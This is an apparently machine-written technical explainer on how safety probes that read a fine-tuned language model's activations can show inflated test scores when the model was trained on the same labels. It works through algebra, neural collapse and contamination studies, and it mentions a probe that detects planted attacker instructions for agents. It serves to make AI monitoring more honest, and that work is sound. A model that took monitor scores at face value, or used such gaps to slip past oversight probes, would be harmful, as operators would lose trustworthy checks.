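# Label leakage in safety probes trained on representations already fitted to the same labels

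## What a probe's test score is meant to show

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations to flag harmful requests, deceptive answers, or anything else the model's operator wants to catch. The model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google already uses probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. The usual evidence of how well a probe will do on new inputs is its test score, meaning its accuracy on labelled examples kept out of its training. That score can be too high if the developers have already trained the monitored model on the labels in the test.

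Suppose a team collects 2,000 prompts and labels half of them harmful and half harmless. It fine-tunes a language model to refuse the harmful prompts and answer the rest, then freezes its weights. The team runs the same 2,000 prompts through the frozen model, records the activations, and trains a probe on them to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It tests the probe with five-fold cross-validation. This means it trains a probe on 1,600 prompts and tests it on the other 400, does this five times with a different 400 each time, and reports the average score.

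In each round, the team tests the probe on 400 prompts it has not trained on, but the model has trained on all 2,000 prompts and their labels. The model's activations can therefore already encode the test labels, so the team's score may be much higher than the probe would get on prompts that are new to both.

### Activations, probes and the stages before them

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token. These vectors are called activations, or the model's representation of the prompt. The team needs one vector per prompt, so it can use the last token's vector or average the vectors of all the tokens.

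A linear probe multiplies each entry of that vector by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for prompt $x$, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. To train the probe, the team keeps the model fixed and looks for the $w$ and $b$ that bring $p(x)$ close to 1 on harmful prompts and close to 0 on harmless ones. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers, since probes take readings at many places in a network without changing it.

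Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. This changes the model's weights, and therefore its activations for every prompt, including prompts outside that dataset. A stage of the pipeline is any step fitted to data, so fine-tuning and the probe are both stages, as is the alarm threshold if the team picks it by looking at scores.

Many pipelines also contain a reward model, which is trained on preference judgements to give responses a numerical score. The team might have asked people to choose between a refusal and an answer for each of its 2,000 prompts, trained a reward model on their choices, and fine-tuned the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The fine-tuning data would contain no harm labels, but equivalent judgements would still have shaped the activations.

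Representation data are used to fit the representation, probe data to train the probe, selection data to make choices such as which layer to use or where to set the threshold, and test data to measure accuracy. An example is seen if it was used with its label to fit the representation, and fresh otherwise. The team's pipeline uses the same 2,000 prompts as representation, probe and test data, and the team has no fresh examples.

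### From probe scores to a reported number

A probe's accuracy on its own training prompts is nearly worthless as evidence, so probes need to be scored on separate test data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports that a linear probe on a single token in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, has 3,584 weights. Because it has more weights than the 1,600 training prompts, such a probe can usually fit any labelling of them perfectly, even one chosen by coin flips.

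Cross-validation supplies test data without permanently setting any labels aside. The course notes in Stanford's *K-fold cross-validation* describe splitting the data into $K$ subsets, called folds, then training on all but one fold and computing the error on the fold left out. This is repeated until each fold has been left out once, and the errors are averaged. Every prompt then has an out-of-fold score, from a probe that was not trained on that prompt.

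Teams most often summarise these scores as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Its meaning is simpler than its name. Draw one harmful and one harmless prompt at random, and AUROC is the probability that the harmful one has the higher score, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

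where $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the scores of a random positive and a random negative example. With 1,000 prompts of each kind there are a million pairs, and if the harmful prompt wins in 950,000 of them the AUROC is 0.95. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

To act on a ranking, though, an operator has to pick a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. The false positive rate is then the share of harmless prompts that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that it catches. Since false alarms cost money and annoy users, the usual practice is to fix the false positive rate at a low value, such as 1%, and report the recall at that rate.

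A probe with a high AUROC can still have very low recall at a low false positive rate. Suppose that 50 of the team's 1,000 harmless prompts (questions about computer security, say) score above every harmful prompt, and the other 950 score below every harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.95. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor may flag only 10 harmless prompts, all 10 come from the top 50, and recall is zero. At a rate of 5%, recall is 100%. Gao found a similar gap in practice when testing a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will carry out instructions an attacker has planted in its data. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Some of the gap comes from a change of unit, because Gao computed AUROC over single attempts and counted alarms over cases of ten attempts each, and 38 cases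 make a small test. Still, the AUROC alone did not reveal the problem. For the same reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, replaced ordinary AUROC with a version that concentrates on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

### What the number estimates, and when

Whichever measure the team chooses, the test score is meant to estimate the probe's performance on new inputs. The test prompts stand in for prompts that users have not written yet, so the pipeline must treat both the same way. New prompts arrive without labels, so the estimate is valid only if no fitted stage used the test prompts' labels. The scikit-learn documentation, in *Common pitfalls*, defines data leakage as building a model with information that would not be available at prediction time. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*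 (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes the symptom as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers handled the data and is absent from the population they want to draw conclusions about.

Label leakage is the kind of leakage that matters for probes. It occurs when information about a test example's label reaches the classifier by a route that will not exist for new inputs. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) distinguishes a direct form, in which the label itself is among the features, from an indirect form, in which the features reflect decisions that somebody made knowing the label. The team's pipeline has the indirect form because fine-tuning used the labels to adjust the activations, although nobody wrote the labels into them.

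The Stanford notes describe a simulation of 200 patients, each with 1,000 random gene measurements and a diagnosis assigned by coin flip, so no classifier can do better than about 50% error. If the analyst uses all 200 patients to pick the 20 genes that correlate best with the diagnosis, and only then cross-validates a classifier on those genes, the estimated error is 3%. If the analyst instead selects the genes inside each fold, the estimate returns to nearly 50%. The cross-validation code was correct both times, but the first time it left out a step that used the labels.

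### Three claims that a score may have to support

People use probe scores to argue for quite different things, and the evidence that would settle one claim can be useless for another.

An operator mostly cares whether this monitor, meaning one fine-tuned model, one probe and one threshold, all fixed, works on new inputs. Testing that requires examples that no stage has used and that resemble the traffic the monitor will face. Unused examples can still differ from that traffic. Kramár and colleagues share no prompts between their training, validation and test sets, and they also deliberately draw the test sets from different kinds of data, because a probe that works on short prompts can fail on long ones. Thresholds can also fail on new data. In Gao's agent experiment, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases.

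A researcher who compares methods wants to know whether *this training procedure works on average*, over the many datasets that somebody might have collected. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, write the two quantities as

$$\mathrm{Err}_{XY} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\hat{f}(X_{\text{new}}), Y_{\text{new}}) \mid (X, Y)\right], \qquad \mathrm{Err} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Err}_{XY}\right]$$

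where $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is, $\hat{f}$ is the model fitted to the training data $(X, Y)$, and the second average runs over all the training sets that might have turned up. $\mathrm{Err}_{XY}$ belongs to the model at hand and $\mathrm{Err}$ to the procedure. One would like cross-validation to estimate the error of the model at hand. Bates and colleagues prove that for ordinary linear regression it estimates the average error of the procedure instead. In that setting, once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. The usual error bars are too narrow as well. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

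Even a clean cross-validation is better evidence about a training procedure than about the monitor it produces. The five probes in the team's test are not the one it will deploy if it retrains on all 2,000 prompts at the end, as most teams would. The team's own cross-validation falls short even as evidence about the procedure. Repeating the procedure on another 2,000 prompts would mean fine-tuning the model and then training a probe, but the five folds repeat only the probe training. They therefore estimate how well a probe separates prompts the model has already trained on, which is rarely useful to know.

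Interpretability researchers often want to show that the original model already represented the distinction between harmful and harmless before anybody fine-tuned on it. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's performance depends on the probe, the probe's training data, the model, and the model's training data. In the team's pipeline, the same labelled prompts trained both the probe and the last version of the model, so a high score could come from what the model learned in its original training or from what fine-tuning added. A high score on fresh test prompts would show that the fine-tuned model separates harmful from harmless on new inputs, but fine-tuning might still have created that separation.

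Probing the model from before the fine-tuning can show whether it already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes that researchers trained to detect harmful requests in base models, which have had no such tuning, from four model families. The probes ranked prompts about as well on two later versions of the models, even though the later training had rotated the relevant direction in activation space by up to 35 degrees. So in those models, much of the distinction existed before the later training. It is less clear how much of it reflects a concept of harm, because on an independent set of prompts the probes lost much of their advantage over a classifier that uses only the words.

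A high score also has to be compared with a baseline. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained image network, with random weights, cut a probe's test error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Belinkov also stresses that a probe can find information the model doesn't use.

### Why teams probe fine-tuned models at all

Probing a model that has never trained on the labels would avoid the leakage, but operators seldom have that option. They serve users with a fine-tuned model, and only that model's activations are available without extra computation.

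Using a probe saves a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues note that running a second language model of similar ability over every interaction could double the compute needed. With a smaller monitor, Cunningham and colleagues put the overhead at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku screens inputs for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against an illustrative 0.1% for a simple probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates computational savings of six orders of magnitude over language-model monitors of comparable quality. Training the main model to do the monitoring itself would also reuse its computation, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that this could affect its other abilities and make the monitor harder to patch. A probe doesn't change the model, and a team can retrain it with little compute whenever the model changes, an advantage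 that *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also lists.

Labels are the scarce ingredient. Every new model and every new kind of harm calls for a retrained probe and new labels, as Wu and Wei observe, and their measurements give a sense of how much each label is worth. They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels, and found that the error, which they define as 1 − AUROC, falls from 0.5 towards a floor that depends on the model's size. For the Qwen2.5 family, on the task of telling true statements from false ones, the fraction of that distance still to go after $D$ labels is roughly

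$$\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}$$

with $N$ the model's size in billions of parameters. For a seven-billion-parameter model the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.74 with 2,000 labels, where unlimited labels would give 0.90. These are rough figures, since the fit is off by 0.03 in a typical case and by more than 0.1 in the worst one, and Wu and Wei built their examples to be hard. Now let the team keep its stages apart, with 1,000 prompts for fine-tuning and the other 1,000 for the probe. The predicted AUROC drops to about 0.68, before the team has put a single prompt aside for testing.

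## How labels get into the representation

Using separate data for each stage reduces accuracy, so it helps to know how badly a reused label can distort the score. Nobody can calculate this for most pipelines, but a few lines of algebra are enough for a pipeline of two simple regressions, and much of the reasoning also applies to fine-tuned language models.

### Two stages and coin-flip labels

Suppose we have $n = 200$ examples and flip a coin to give each one a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1. Each example also has $d$ random features, drawn independently of the labels. No classifier can beat 50% on new examples, so a test score well above 50% is wrong.

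Stage one is ordinary least squares. It picks one weight per feature so that the weighted sums of the features come as close as possible to the labels, in total squared error. With the features in a matrix $Z$, one row per example, the fitted values are

$$f = Hy, \qquad H = Z(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top$$

This stage stands in for fine-tuning, and the fitted value $f_i$ stands in for the activations, reduced to one number per example. In stage two, a probe predicts $y_i$ from $f_i$.

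The matrix $H$ depends only on the features. For a single example the formula reads

$$f_i = h_{ii}\,y_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h_{ij}\,y_j$$

The fitted value for example $i$ includes that example's own label, multiplied by its leverage, $h_{ii}$. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and averages $d/n$, because the diagonal entries of $H$ add up to the number of features, $d$. The more features there are per example, the more closely the fit can match each individual label.

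The rest of the sum is independent of $y_i$, since the other labels come from separate coin flips. It has mean zero and variance $\sum_{j \neq i} h_{ij}^2$. Refitting the fitted values leaves them unchanged, so $H^2 = H$, and the squares in row $i$, including $h_{ii}^2$, therefore add up to $h_{ii}$. Subtracting $h_{ii}^2$ leaves a variance of $h_{ii}(1-h_{ii})$.

Now predict each label from the sign of $f_i$. If every leverage is close to the average, $h = d/n$, and the noise is roughly normal, the share of correct predictions is

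$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{\sqrt{h(1-h)}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{h}{1-h}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For the AUROC, the scores of a positive and a negative example are $2h$ apart on average and the variance of their difference is $2h(1-h)$, which gives $\Phi(\sqrt{2h/(1-h)})$. With 200 examples the numbers come out as follows.

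| Features $d$ | Leverage $h$ | Apparent accuracy | Apparent AUROC | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 63% | 0.68 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.79 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 84% | 0.92 | 50% |

With 100 features, each fitted value is half the example's own label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The prediction is wrong only if the noise exceeds one standard deviation in the direction opposite the label, so it is right 84% of the time. A fresh example's label was not used in the fit, so its score is a weighted sum of other examples' random labels and agrees with its own label half the time.

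With 200 features, the leverage reaches 1, the noise disappears, and $f_i$ equals $y_i$ for every example. Fine-tuning usually adjusts millions of weights or more to fit the team's 2,000 labels, so in principle it can reproduce all of them. How closely it does so in practice depends a good deal on how long the team trains.

Coin-flip labels are the worst case. If the features partly predict the labels, least squares recovers the predictable part and adds a share $h$ of the rest. If the features determine the labels completely, the probe scores the same on seen and fresh examples. The inflation therefore can't exceed the probe's true error rate. A probe that is right on 95% of new prompts can appear at most five points more accurate than it is. That can still badly mislead an operator, because a monitor that misclassifies one prompt in 20 may appear to misclassify one in 1,000.

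### Why cross-validation misses it

Suppose someone runs five-fold cross-validation on stage two. The probe learns from 160 fitted values that a positive $f_i$ goes with a label of +1, and it applies this rule to the other 40. Those 40 values were also fitted using their own labels, so the rule works on them as it did in training. With 100 features, the cross-validated accuracy is about 84%.

The cross-validation loop leaves out the step that used the labels, as it did with the random genes in the Stanford simulation. Stage two has not overfitted, since it is little more than a threshold. Using a different kind of probe or different folds would make no difference. Refitting the least squares in each round without that round's 40 test examples would bring the estimate back to about 50%. So would training the probe on the original features $Z$, because they have not been fitted to the labels.

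The inflated score can also make the probe worse. Suppose the probe in a pipeline with real labels takes $f_i$ and the output of a keyword filter as inputs. On the training data, $f_i$ looks more reliable than it will be on new inputs, so the probe gives it too much weight and the filter too little.

With least squares, one can take the label back out:

$$f_{(-i)} = \frac{f_i - h_{ii}\,y_i}{1 - h_{ii}}$$

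This is exactly the prediction least squares would have made on example $i$ after fitting only the other 199. To see why, suppose we replace $y_i$ with that prediction and fit all 200 examples again. The fit to the 199 already passes through the new point, so adding the point doesn't change the fit, and the fitted value at $i$ is $f_{(-i)}$. By the formula for $f_i$, the fitted value is also $f_i - h_{ii}y_i + h_{ii}f_{(-i)}$. Setting the two equal and solving for $f_{(-i)}$ gives the correction.

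For example, suppose a point with a leverage of 0.5 and a label of +1 has a fitted value of 0.3, which has the right sign. Its corrected value is $(0.3 - 0.5)/0.5 = -0.4$, which has the wrong sign. The original prediction was right only because the point's own label contributed 0.5 to the fitted value.

Shang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-validation Revisited*, write the same correction in matrix form for medical studies that first build a score from gene measurements and then combine it with clinical data. They call the reuse of $y_i$ in the first stage "essentially 'cheating'". The correction repairs the accuracy estimate, but ordinary significance tests on the corrected score are still unreliable. Examples $i$ and $j$ each contribute their label to the other's score, so each pair counts twice. With useless features, many examples and no other inputs, the usual test statistic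 tends to $(C - p)/\sqrt{C}$, where $p$ is the number of features and $C$ is a chi-squared variable with $p$ degrees of freedom. For 20 features its standard deviation is about 1.5, but a standard test assumes 1 and would too often find a useless first stage useful.

A deep network has no such formula. The practical equivalent is to refit the earlier stage without the example in question, as pre-validation and stacking do.

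### Neural collapse

Training moves a deep network's activations much as it moves weighted sums of fixed features, although the activations are not such sums. A classifier's last layer is a linear classifier on the activations below it, so training can lower the error on a seen example by shifting that example's activations towards the side of the decision boundary that matches its label.

If training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly, the activations tend towards a state that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and named neural collapse. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews its four parts. In the last hidden layer, the activations of all training examples in a class converge on the class average. The class averages move as far apart as they can, at equal distances from each other. The weights of the final layer line up with those averages,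 and the network assigns each example to the class with the nearest average. With two classes, the harmful training prompts would end up at one point and the harmless ones at another. Collapse is a matter of degree, and *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that measured values never reach exactly zero, the value for complete collapse.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, checked whether the collapse extends to examples outside the training set. They trained three families of image classifier on five standard datasets for 80,000 steps each, until the networks made no errors on their training images and the training loss was close to zero. Then they measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them:

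$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_k\,\lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the last hidden layer's activation vector for image $x$, $\mu_y$ is the average vector for that image's class, and $\mu$ is the average of the class averages. A ratio of zero means complete collapse. Hui and colleagues computed the ratio separately for the training and test images.

On the training images, the ratio fell almost to zero for many combinations of dataset and network, though not always on the three datasets of colour photographs. On the test images, it stayed well above the training value and was never negligible for any dataset or network. Hui and colleagues also tried a looser criterion, under which test images only had to gather at a few points and could land on the wrong one. The test images did not meet this criterion either. The stricter criterion requires every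 new image to land on the point for its own class. This could hardly hold in general, because a network trained on ten images would then contain the best possible classifier.

For a probe, full collapse corresponds to the least squares example with a leverage of 1. Suppose fine-tuning has moved all of the team's 1,000 harmful prompts to one point and all 1,000 harmless prompts to another. A probe trained on 1,600 of them separates the remaining 400 perfectly, so cross-validation reports an AUROC of 1. Fresh prompts don't land on either point, so this score doesn't measure how well the probe ranks them. If the labels had been coin flips, cross-validation would still report 1, but the AUROC on fresh prompts would be 0.5.

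Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, came close to this limiting case by training a small network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits for 200 passes through the data. In runs where every image had a random digit as its label, accuracy on test images was 10.1%, against 10% for guessing. Across all runs, with various amounts of label noise, they also measured how much information the network's predictions contained about an image's assigned label beyond what its true digit gives away. On training images, this was above the chance range in 99% of the checks made after memorisation had set in. On test images with newly drawn noisy labels, it was within the chance range in 93% of the checks. The separation on training images was not quite perfect, as no run with corrupted labels reached 99.9% accuracy on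 its training labels. Baygorrea and Gomes did not train a probe, but the network's output layer is a linear classifier on the last hidden layer, so a linear probe there could have recovered the same information.

Collapse alone does not prove that a score is inflated. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that when the classes start out well separated, training can produce both approximate collapse and a small error on new examples. This matches the least squares case in which the features determine the labels. If harmful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart, a collapsed model may classify new prompts nearly as well as training prompts, but only a test on new prompts can show whether it does.

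### Fine-tuned language models

The most direct evidence that training labels end up in a language model's activations comes from Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*. They fine-tuned four small language models on 12 text classification tasks, two of them about hate speech, after replacing 15% of the training labels with random wrong ones. At each layer, they drew a line between the average activations of two classes and recorded where the mislabelled examples fell along it. The classes overlapped in the early layers, but in later layers the mislabelled texts moved gradually away from their true class and towards the class given by their false label.

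Dankers and Titov also trained probes on each layer. Like the team, they trained and tested the probes on separate examples, all of which the language model had already trained on. In the later layers, the probes predicted a text's false label better than its true one. The false label was drawn at random, so the probes could not have inferred it from the text, and they had not trained on that text themselves. The label got into the activations when the language model trained on the text.

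The models agreed with more than 99.3% of their training labels, including the false ones. If 15% of the labels on fresh texts were corrupted in the same way, no classifier could be expected to agree with more than 85% of them. On labels like these, the score on seen examples is therefore inflated by at least 14 points.

Dankers and Titov deliberately trained for 50 epochs, well past convergence. Shorter fine-tuning seems to have less effect. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model BERT to label online comments as toxic or not and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also fine-tuned an image model on two other tasks. They found no strong neural collapse after the usual number of training steps, or after more than three times as many. Their measure of collapse differed by less than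 a factor of ten between training and held-out data. They had expected to find collapse because it would have explained why retraining a network's last layer makes it more accurate on small groups.

Two datasets can be "within an order of magnitude" on this measure, called $\mathcal{NC}_1$, and still give a probe very different scores. With two classes, $\mathcal{NC}_1 = 2\sigma^2/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the class averages and $\sigma$ is the spread within the classes along the line that joins them. If the scores along that line are roughly normal, their AUROC is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{\mathcal{NC}_1})$. For illustration, a value of 1 on held-out data would give an AUROC of 0.84, and a value of 0.1 on training data would give one above 0.999. Leakage can also occur without collapse. In the least squares example with 20 features, the fitted values of the two classes overlap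 heavily, but the apparent accuracy is still 13 points too high.

Models that have only learned to predict the next word are further still from collapse. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) breaks down the variation in the activations of 14 such models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In all but one, 79% to 91% of the variation was between different contexts of the same token. A model needs those differences to continue a text. The team's model is somewhere in between. It has learned to produce refusals and answers, which are still text, but the choice between them depends on a two-way label. Its activations for seen prompts have therefore probably shifted towards the label without losing all other information, though this is an inference, and the size of the shift will differ between pipelines.

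### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Most of the measurements come from image classifiers or small language models, and few involve a probe. The least squares example predicts the direction of the effect for several of the factors, and the experiments mostly agree with it, but the size of these effects for a safety probe is still largely unknown.

Training for more epochs makes leakage worse, because activations become more specific to single examples. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measured this specificity in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They assigned each of 1.28 million photographs one of 100,000 random labels and trained a single linear layer to predict that label from a network's activations. On an untrained network the layer failed. By the end of 90 epochs of ordinary training on the real classes, it got about 70%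 of the random labels right. This isn't leakage, because the random labels never influenced the rest of the network, but it shows that longer training lets a simple classifier attach arbitrary labels to single examples. For language models, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a study by Tänzer and colleagues in which BERT went through phases of fitting, settling and then memorisation, and mislabelled examples drifted through the activation space only in the last phase.

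Hui and colleagues remark, without testing it, that training for less than one epoch should largely prevent collapse, because a network that sees each example at most once can't fit its training set closely. Some leakage can remain, though. Suppose that stage one in the least squares example takes a single gradient step from zero, using every label exactly once. With independent features of equal size, the apparent accuracy is then about $\Phi(\sqrt{d/n})$. For 100 features this gives 76%, compared with 84% after a full fit, and for 20 features it gives 62%, compared with 63%. In a language model the trace of one pass is probably much harder to detect, because a single small update moves the activations only slightly compared with their existing variation. A team that fine-tunes for one epoch therefore has reason to expect less inflation, but it can't assume that there is none.

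Models with more capacity fit their training labels more easily, as $h = d/n$ suggests. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers in the training data, larger models reached high training accuracy sooner with each of three optimisers. Restricting what fine-tuning can change seems to help. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites Kim and colleagues (2024), who compared full fine-tuning with methods that train only a small number of added weights, at label noise of 20% to 60%. The restricted methods were generally more robust, which Kim and colleagues attributed to a smaller capacity to memorise. That such methods also reduce the inflation of a probe's score is an inference from this result.

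Regularisation (any technique that discourages a close fit to the training data) has a less certain effect. Becker and colleagues found that dropout, weight decay and label smoothing all lowered the share of random labels that their linear layer could predict. But in the least squares example, even extreme weight decay only lowers the apparent accuracy to the single-step figures, because it shrinks the noise along with the label's share of the fitted value.

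More training data narrows the gap between how tightly training and test activations cluster within each class. When Hui and colleagues raised the number of training images for one network from 12,500 to 50,000, the test activations became tighter and the training activations looser. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) gives an upper bound on the gap between within-class spread on the training data and on the whole population. The bound is of order $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of training examples per class, so four times as many examples would halve it. For safety teams with only a few thousand labelled prompts, the gap can be large.

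Errors in the labels widen the gap, because a model can match a wrong label only by memorising it. In the arithmetic experiments, models fitted wrong answers faster than right ones, and the difference was largest when wrong answers were rare. Label errors also reduce accuracy on new inputs. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, flipping 40% of the training labels for a sentiment task lowered the accuracy of Qwen2, a language model with half a billion parameters, from 94% to 58%. The label error rate also gives a rough check on reported scores. If annotators mislabel 10% of prompts at random, we shouldn't expect a monitor to agree with more than 90% of fresh labels, and a much higher score suggests that labels have leaked.

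A harder task leaves more room between the true accuracy and 100%, but it also makes collapse slower or less complete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites measurements in which the ratio of within-class to between-class variance at the end of training was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits and above 1 for a subset of the photograph collection ImageNet. It is an open question which of these opposing effects matters more for a given safety task.

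Later layers usually contain more of the label. In a small network that Hui and colleagues trained on 1,000 digits, the last hidden layer collapsed first and furthest, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. Becker and colleagues could predict almost none of their random labels from the first layer and far more from the deeper ones. In language models, the pattern varies by task. Dankers and Titov found that mislabelled examples crossed over to the wrong class in early layers for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and in late layers for topic classification. The crossing generally came later on tasks where the model did better on new data. To undo the memorisation, Dankers and Titov replaced the bottom six of 12 layers with layers from a model trained on the correct labels, and the mislabelled examples no longer crossed over on any task. Replacing the top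 six had a similar effect on only a few tasks. A team that moves its probe to an earlier layer may therefore reduce the leakage, but it would need fresh prompts to measure by how much.

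## Which overlaps between stages distort the score

The team's pipeline uses the same 2,000 prompts at every stage, which is an extreme case. Most pipelines share only some examples between stages, or only a source of examples, and some of this sharing doesn't distort the test score. A team can start to find the overlaps by listing what each stage used.

### A table of the stages

The table needs one row for each step fitted to data and a last row for the test. Below is the table for the team's pipeline, assuming the team also picked the probe's layer by comparing cross-validated scores and set the threshold on out-of-fold scores.

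| Stage | Examples | Labels | Source of the labels | Choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training of the language model | Web pages, books and code, with no full list available | None on purpose | None | Which model to use |
| Fine-tuning | All 2,000 prompts | Refuse or answer, following the harm labels | The team's annotators | When to stop training |
| Probe | 1,600 prompts in each fold | Harmful or harmless | The same annotators | Layer, by cross-validated score |
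| Threshold | Out-of-fold scores of the 1,000 harmless prompts | Harmless | The same annotators | 1% false positive rate |
| Test (fits nothing) | All 2,000 prompts, 400 at a time | Harmful or harmless | The same annotators | None |

A reward model would get its own row. The source of the labels has a column because stages with different prompts can still share annotators or use labels from the same model.

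Comparing each row of the table with the last one shows which stages overlap with the test. Fine-tuning and the test both use all 2,000 prompts with their harm labels, so the test contains no new examples. Listing individual prompt identifiers is safer than listing dataset names, because two datasets with different names can contain the same public prompts.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a similar document, the model info sheet. Researchers who fill it in must argue in writing that the test set is separate from every training step, that each feature is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population their claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that nobody can verify a sheet without the study's code and data.

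The first row is the hardest to fill in, but *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) gives a reason to keep it even if the original model shows no sign of having been trained on the test. In its experiments, researchers put five copies of mathematics and coding tests into a model's pretraining data and then continued pretraining on other text. At that point, the copies gave no consistent advantage. After further training on the tasks themselves, the models pretrained on the tests outscored those that weren't by more than two percentage points in all but one comparison, and by up to four.

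### Test examples the model has already trained on

When the test data overlap the representation data, as they do in the team's pipeline, the score is usually too high.

Magar and Schwartz (2022) tested this overlap in a controlled experiment in *Data Contamination*. They randomly divided film-review sentences, each labelled with one of five sentiment grades, into a training set and two test sets of 1,000 sentences each. They pretrained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with the training set and one of the test sets, labels included. Then they fine-tuned it on the training set alone and compared its accuracy on the two test sets. Because the split was random, any consistent gap must come from the labels in the pretraining data.

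With 200 copies of the labelled sentences in the pretraining data, the gap was almost 40 points. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, it fell below one point, although the pretrained model was still 15 points better at filling in the labels of seen sentences than those of unseen ones. A model can therefore retain labels that a later stage doesn't use. Neither figure applies directly to a safety probe. In the team's pipeline, the labels determine the training target for every prompt, and no other training dilutes them before the probe reads the activations. But Magar and Schwartz retrained the whole model in the second stage, whereas a probe can only use what is already in the activations.

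Overlap between stages raises the score only if both stages use the same labels. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examines photographs that appear in both the training and validation sets of ImageNet. Nearly 99% of these duplicates are labeled differently in the two sets. On those with conflicting labels, two standard networks were right only about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% on the whole validation set, because they repeated the training label. They were right on all 11 duplicates with matching labels. A safety team that corrects some of its labels between fine-tuning and testing can expect a similar drop in accuracy on the corrected prompts.

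### When only part of the test set is seen

Often only some of the test examples are seen. If $s$ is their share of the test set, the reported accuracy is an average of two accuracies:

$$A_{\text{reported}} = s\,A_{\text{seen}} + (1 - s)\,A_{\text{fresh}}$$

If half the test set is seen, and the monitor is right on 99% of the seen examples and 90% of the unseen ones, the reported accuracy is 94.5%. An operator who relies on that figure expects about 11 errors in 200 new prompts but gets about 20.

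Subtracting $A_{\text{fresh}}$ from both sides gives the inflation, $s(A_{\text{seen}} - A_{\text{fresh}})$, which is 4.5 points here. Researchers who study contaminated benchmarks use the same quantity. *Lost in Inference* (2024) calls it the estimated performance gain and defines it as the score on the full test set minus the score on the uncontaminated part.

The share of overlap alone doesn't determine how much the score is inflated, because accuracy on seen and fresh examples can be nearly the same. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, estimates that 52% of Natural Questions, a question-answering test, also appeared in the pretraining data, with virtually no effect on the score. The estimate counts examples that share runs of eight tokens with the pretraining text. Such an example may have appeared only in part or without its answer, so "contaminated" is a much weaker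 condition than "seen".

Scoring the fresh examples separately and reporting that number is simpler than solving the formula for $A_{\text{fresh}}$. *HRM-Text* (2026) does this for a language model with a billion parameters. A statistical test suggested that contamination had helped the model on one reading benchmark, so the paper also reports the model's score of 81.1 on the 5,904 questions with no detected overlap.

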